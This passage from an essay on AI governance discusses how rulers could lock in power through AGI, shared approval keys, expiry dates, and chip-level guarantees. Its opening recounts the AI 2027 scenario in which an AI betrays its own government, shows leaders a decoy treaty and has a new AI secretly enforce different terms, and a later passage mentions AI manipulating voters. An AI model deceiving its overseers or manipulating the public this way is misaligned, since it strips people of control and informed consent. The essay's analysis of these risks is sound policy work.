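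The American and Chinese AIs in AI 2027 negotiate a treaty like this. They design a new AI to enforce it and chips that can run only that AI. But the Chinese AI has betrayed its own side. The treaty it shows China's leaders is a decoy, and the new AI secretly enforces different terms. The episode is invented, but real rulers who let AI write a permanent agreement could also end up bound by terms they didn't understand.

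In his main example, MacAskill assumes that the rulers can reliably give an AGI the goals they choose, and that one country or alliance dominates the world. Several powers might also establish lasting rule if defence became so much easier than attack that none could conquer the others.

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that immortal AI would have such effects. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, but it works less well over time. Immortality also doesn't guarantee supremacy, since immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks an AI could take over for good only if it suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

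The comparison with firms is fairly weak, because a firm can't bring back its founders to check on today's managers. Software is a better comparison. A stored AGI would stay the same while the world changed, so somebody would have to describe the new world to it before it could give a ruling, and whoever wrote that description could influence the ruling. MacAskill answers that upheavals will become rarer as people run out of major inventions to make, but the agreement would have to survive until then.

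Some people who believe in lock-in admit that the case for it needs work. Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his own discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no detailed technical report to rely on, only informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then does the same for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

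A few people could share power permanently only if their risk of losing it kept shrinking. A council with a 10% chance of losing power each decade would have a 35% chance of lasting a century and only a 0.5% chance of lasting five centuries. But if that chance halved each decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the council would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If even one danger never shrank, its rule would almost certainly end eventually, and quarrels among the keyholders might be such a danger.

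### When a keyholder dies

A council could lock in its rules by accident. Suppose every decision needed the signatures of all five members and nobody had arranged for successors. If one member died, the council could no longer decide anything. Temporary mandates would lapse and some machines would stop, but permanent rules would remain in force, including any that oppressed the public, and nobody could repeal them. If each member had a 2% chance of dying each year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one death within ten years.

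AGI might also help rulers live much longer. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him, then fill the government and army with copies. A keyholder who left a key to such an AI would in effect keep it. But longer lives could make keyholders more dangerous to one another. In Li and colleagues' model of a king's council, caring more about the future leads to more fighting.

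Letting members choose their heirs gives everyone else no say in who holds the keys next. The original members may have accepted one another after years of working together, but they would have to take one another's heirs on trust. If people from two keyholding families married, one person could inherit both keys, and an approval gate that only counted keys would count that person twice.

A key could instead belong to whoever held a particular office, such as chief justice. Power would then shift to whoever made the appointments. If the five keyholders served ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years, a president who filled every vacancy would have chosen three of the five within six years. Somebody would also have to certify each new holder's key, because the gate can't verify who holds an office, and that person could certify a friend's key instead.

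Elections would give the public the most say, provided that losers gave up their keys. The gate could help by automatically cancelling each key when its owner's term ends. But somebody might then delay an election to leave a rival's seat empty. Giving a judge a temporary key that counted only towards stopping actions would make this less useful. A fair handover would still achieve little if the council's AI had manipulated the voters. AI 2027 raises the possibility of a government that looks democratic while its AI keeps public opinion in line with what the committee wants.

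### Expiry dates

Permanent rules are risky when people don't yet know which rules would be good. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. Because AI might cause enormous changes much sooner, they could instead expire once AI has done a certain amount of computing.

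MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Jefferson believed that the earth belonged to the living, and had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. Because his argument relies on people dying, it would be no help against rulers who stayed alive.

Intelsat's temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, but the permanent terms did not take effect until four years after talks on them began. A council could prolong such talks indefinitely if its old keys kept working while they continued.

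An expiry date on the council's powers protects the public only if renewal requires an outsider's signature and the council can't change the approval system or its clock. The designers would also have to decide in advance who takes over when the keys expire. Otherwise the army and public services might stop, and outsiders might feel forced to agree to a renewal to prevent that.

### Keys for judges, lawmakers and citizens

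MacAskill says the most obvious way to run a superintelligence project is to give its governing board the final say, including when the AI's constitution is unclear or needs changing, and warns that the board might then decide what happens to the whole world. Giving outsiders their own keys would be one way to prevent this.

The gate could require a supreme court's key for any use of force at home. The council could abolish this protection by changing the list of required keys, or make it worthless by appointing obedient judges.

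A legislature is harder to bribe or threaten than a small group because it has more members. Its key could be split so that a signature required a majority, such as 218 of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives. A party leader who controlled that majority would effectively control the key, though only until the next election. Davidson and colleagues want legislatures to develop more technical expertise, which would help members understand what they were signing.

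Citizens could also share a key. Tens of millions of people couldn't sign every important order, but a lottery could choose 1,000 of them and the gate could require 501 signatures. If 60% of the public opposed an order, the chance that most of a random 1,000 would support it would be about one in 10 billion. Whoever ran the lottery or kept the list of citizens could defeat this safeguard by adding invented people or leaving out opponents. Someone who controlled the news could also mislead all 1,000.

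Outside keyholders would be too slow to approve urgent military orders. They are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as cancelling an election or changing the list of keyholders. The gate should also require their signature for any change to their own powers, because otherwise the council could remove them as soon as they objected.

### Computing that no quorum can take away

Aarne and Petrie propose fallback rules that would always let small groups of chips run any program. They compare these rules to a bill of rights, because nobody could then completely ban small AI models. The designers could limit the size of these groups to roughly the computing power that criminals could get anyway. Larger models that the authorities had once approved as safe could also stay permitted permanently.

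The guaranteed minimum would let people get advice and check official claims without the council's permission, but it would not give them anything like the council's military power. It might also make majority rule more acceptable to states without a veto, since they could fall back on it if they disliked a new rule. Aarne and Petrie expect the guarantee to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

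If the guarantee were part of a chip's wiring, the council couldn't remove it from existing chips without seizing or destroying them. It could still order factories to leave the guarantee out of new chips, and the old ones would wear out or become obsolete. If the guarantee were only in software, the people who signed updates might be able to delete it, and they might have a good excuse, because better algorithms could make small amounts of computing dangerous.

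### Rules that may only loosen

Under Aarne and Petrie's ratchet for chip rules, new chips would at first run only programs on an approved list, and the authorities would add to the list as they learned which other programs were safe. Owners would never have to worry that a later update could make their chips report on them.

Whoever licensed the chips might bypass the ratchet by refusing to license chips that run old software. The council could also make a new kind of chip without the ratchet.

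The same device would be harmful if it applied to limits on the council. Suppose the council could only loosen a ban on using drones against citizens. Every exception would be permanent, and the ban might eventually disappear. Limits on rulers should therefore be easier to tighten than to loosen.

It isn't always obvious whether a rule gives people more freedom or less. Letting the police use more AI gives the police more freedom and may leave everyone else with less. Aarne and Petrie also found it difficult to put limits on future rules into precise technical terms, even for a principle as simple as not favouring particular states.

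### AI outside the council's control

MacAskill wants citizens to have superintelligent advisers that can help them protect democracy, and ways to communicate that governments can't easily censor. If those advisers ran on the council's computers, the council could switch them off as soon as people began to organise. People who had their own copies of a model would be safer, but they would still need chips and electricity to run them.

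Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share a model permanently without handing over its weights. The owner would send the model to protected chips in other countries and could not take it back. Those countries could use the model privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A council could make the same commitment to its own country's courts, universities and opposition parties. It could not cancel the commitment electronically, but if it had an army of drones, it could seize the chips.

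Powerful AI outside the council's control would weaken the shared-key system, because a member who broke away could use it. It could also help criminals, and rival developers might take more risks to stay ahead. These are good reasons for some central control, but Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could lock in its own values. MacAskill accepts part of this with his "lock-in paradox", the idea that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later.
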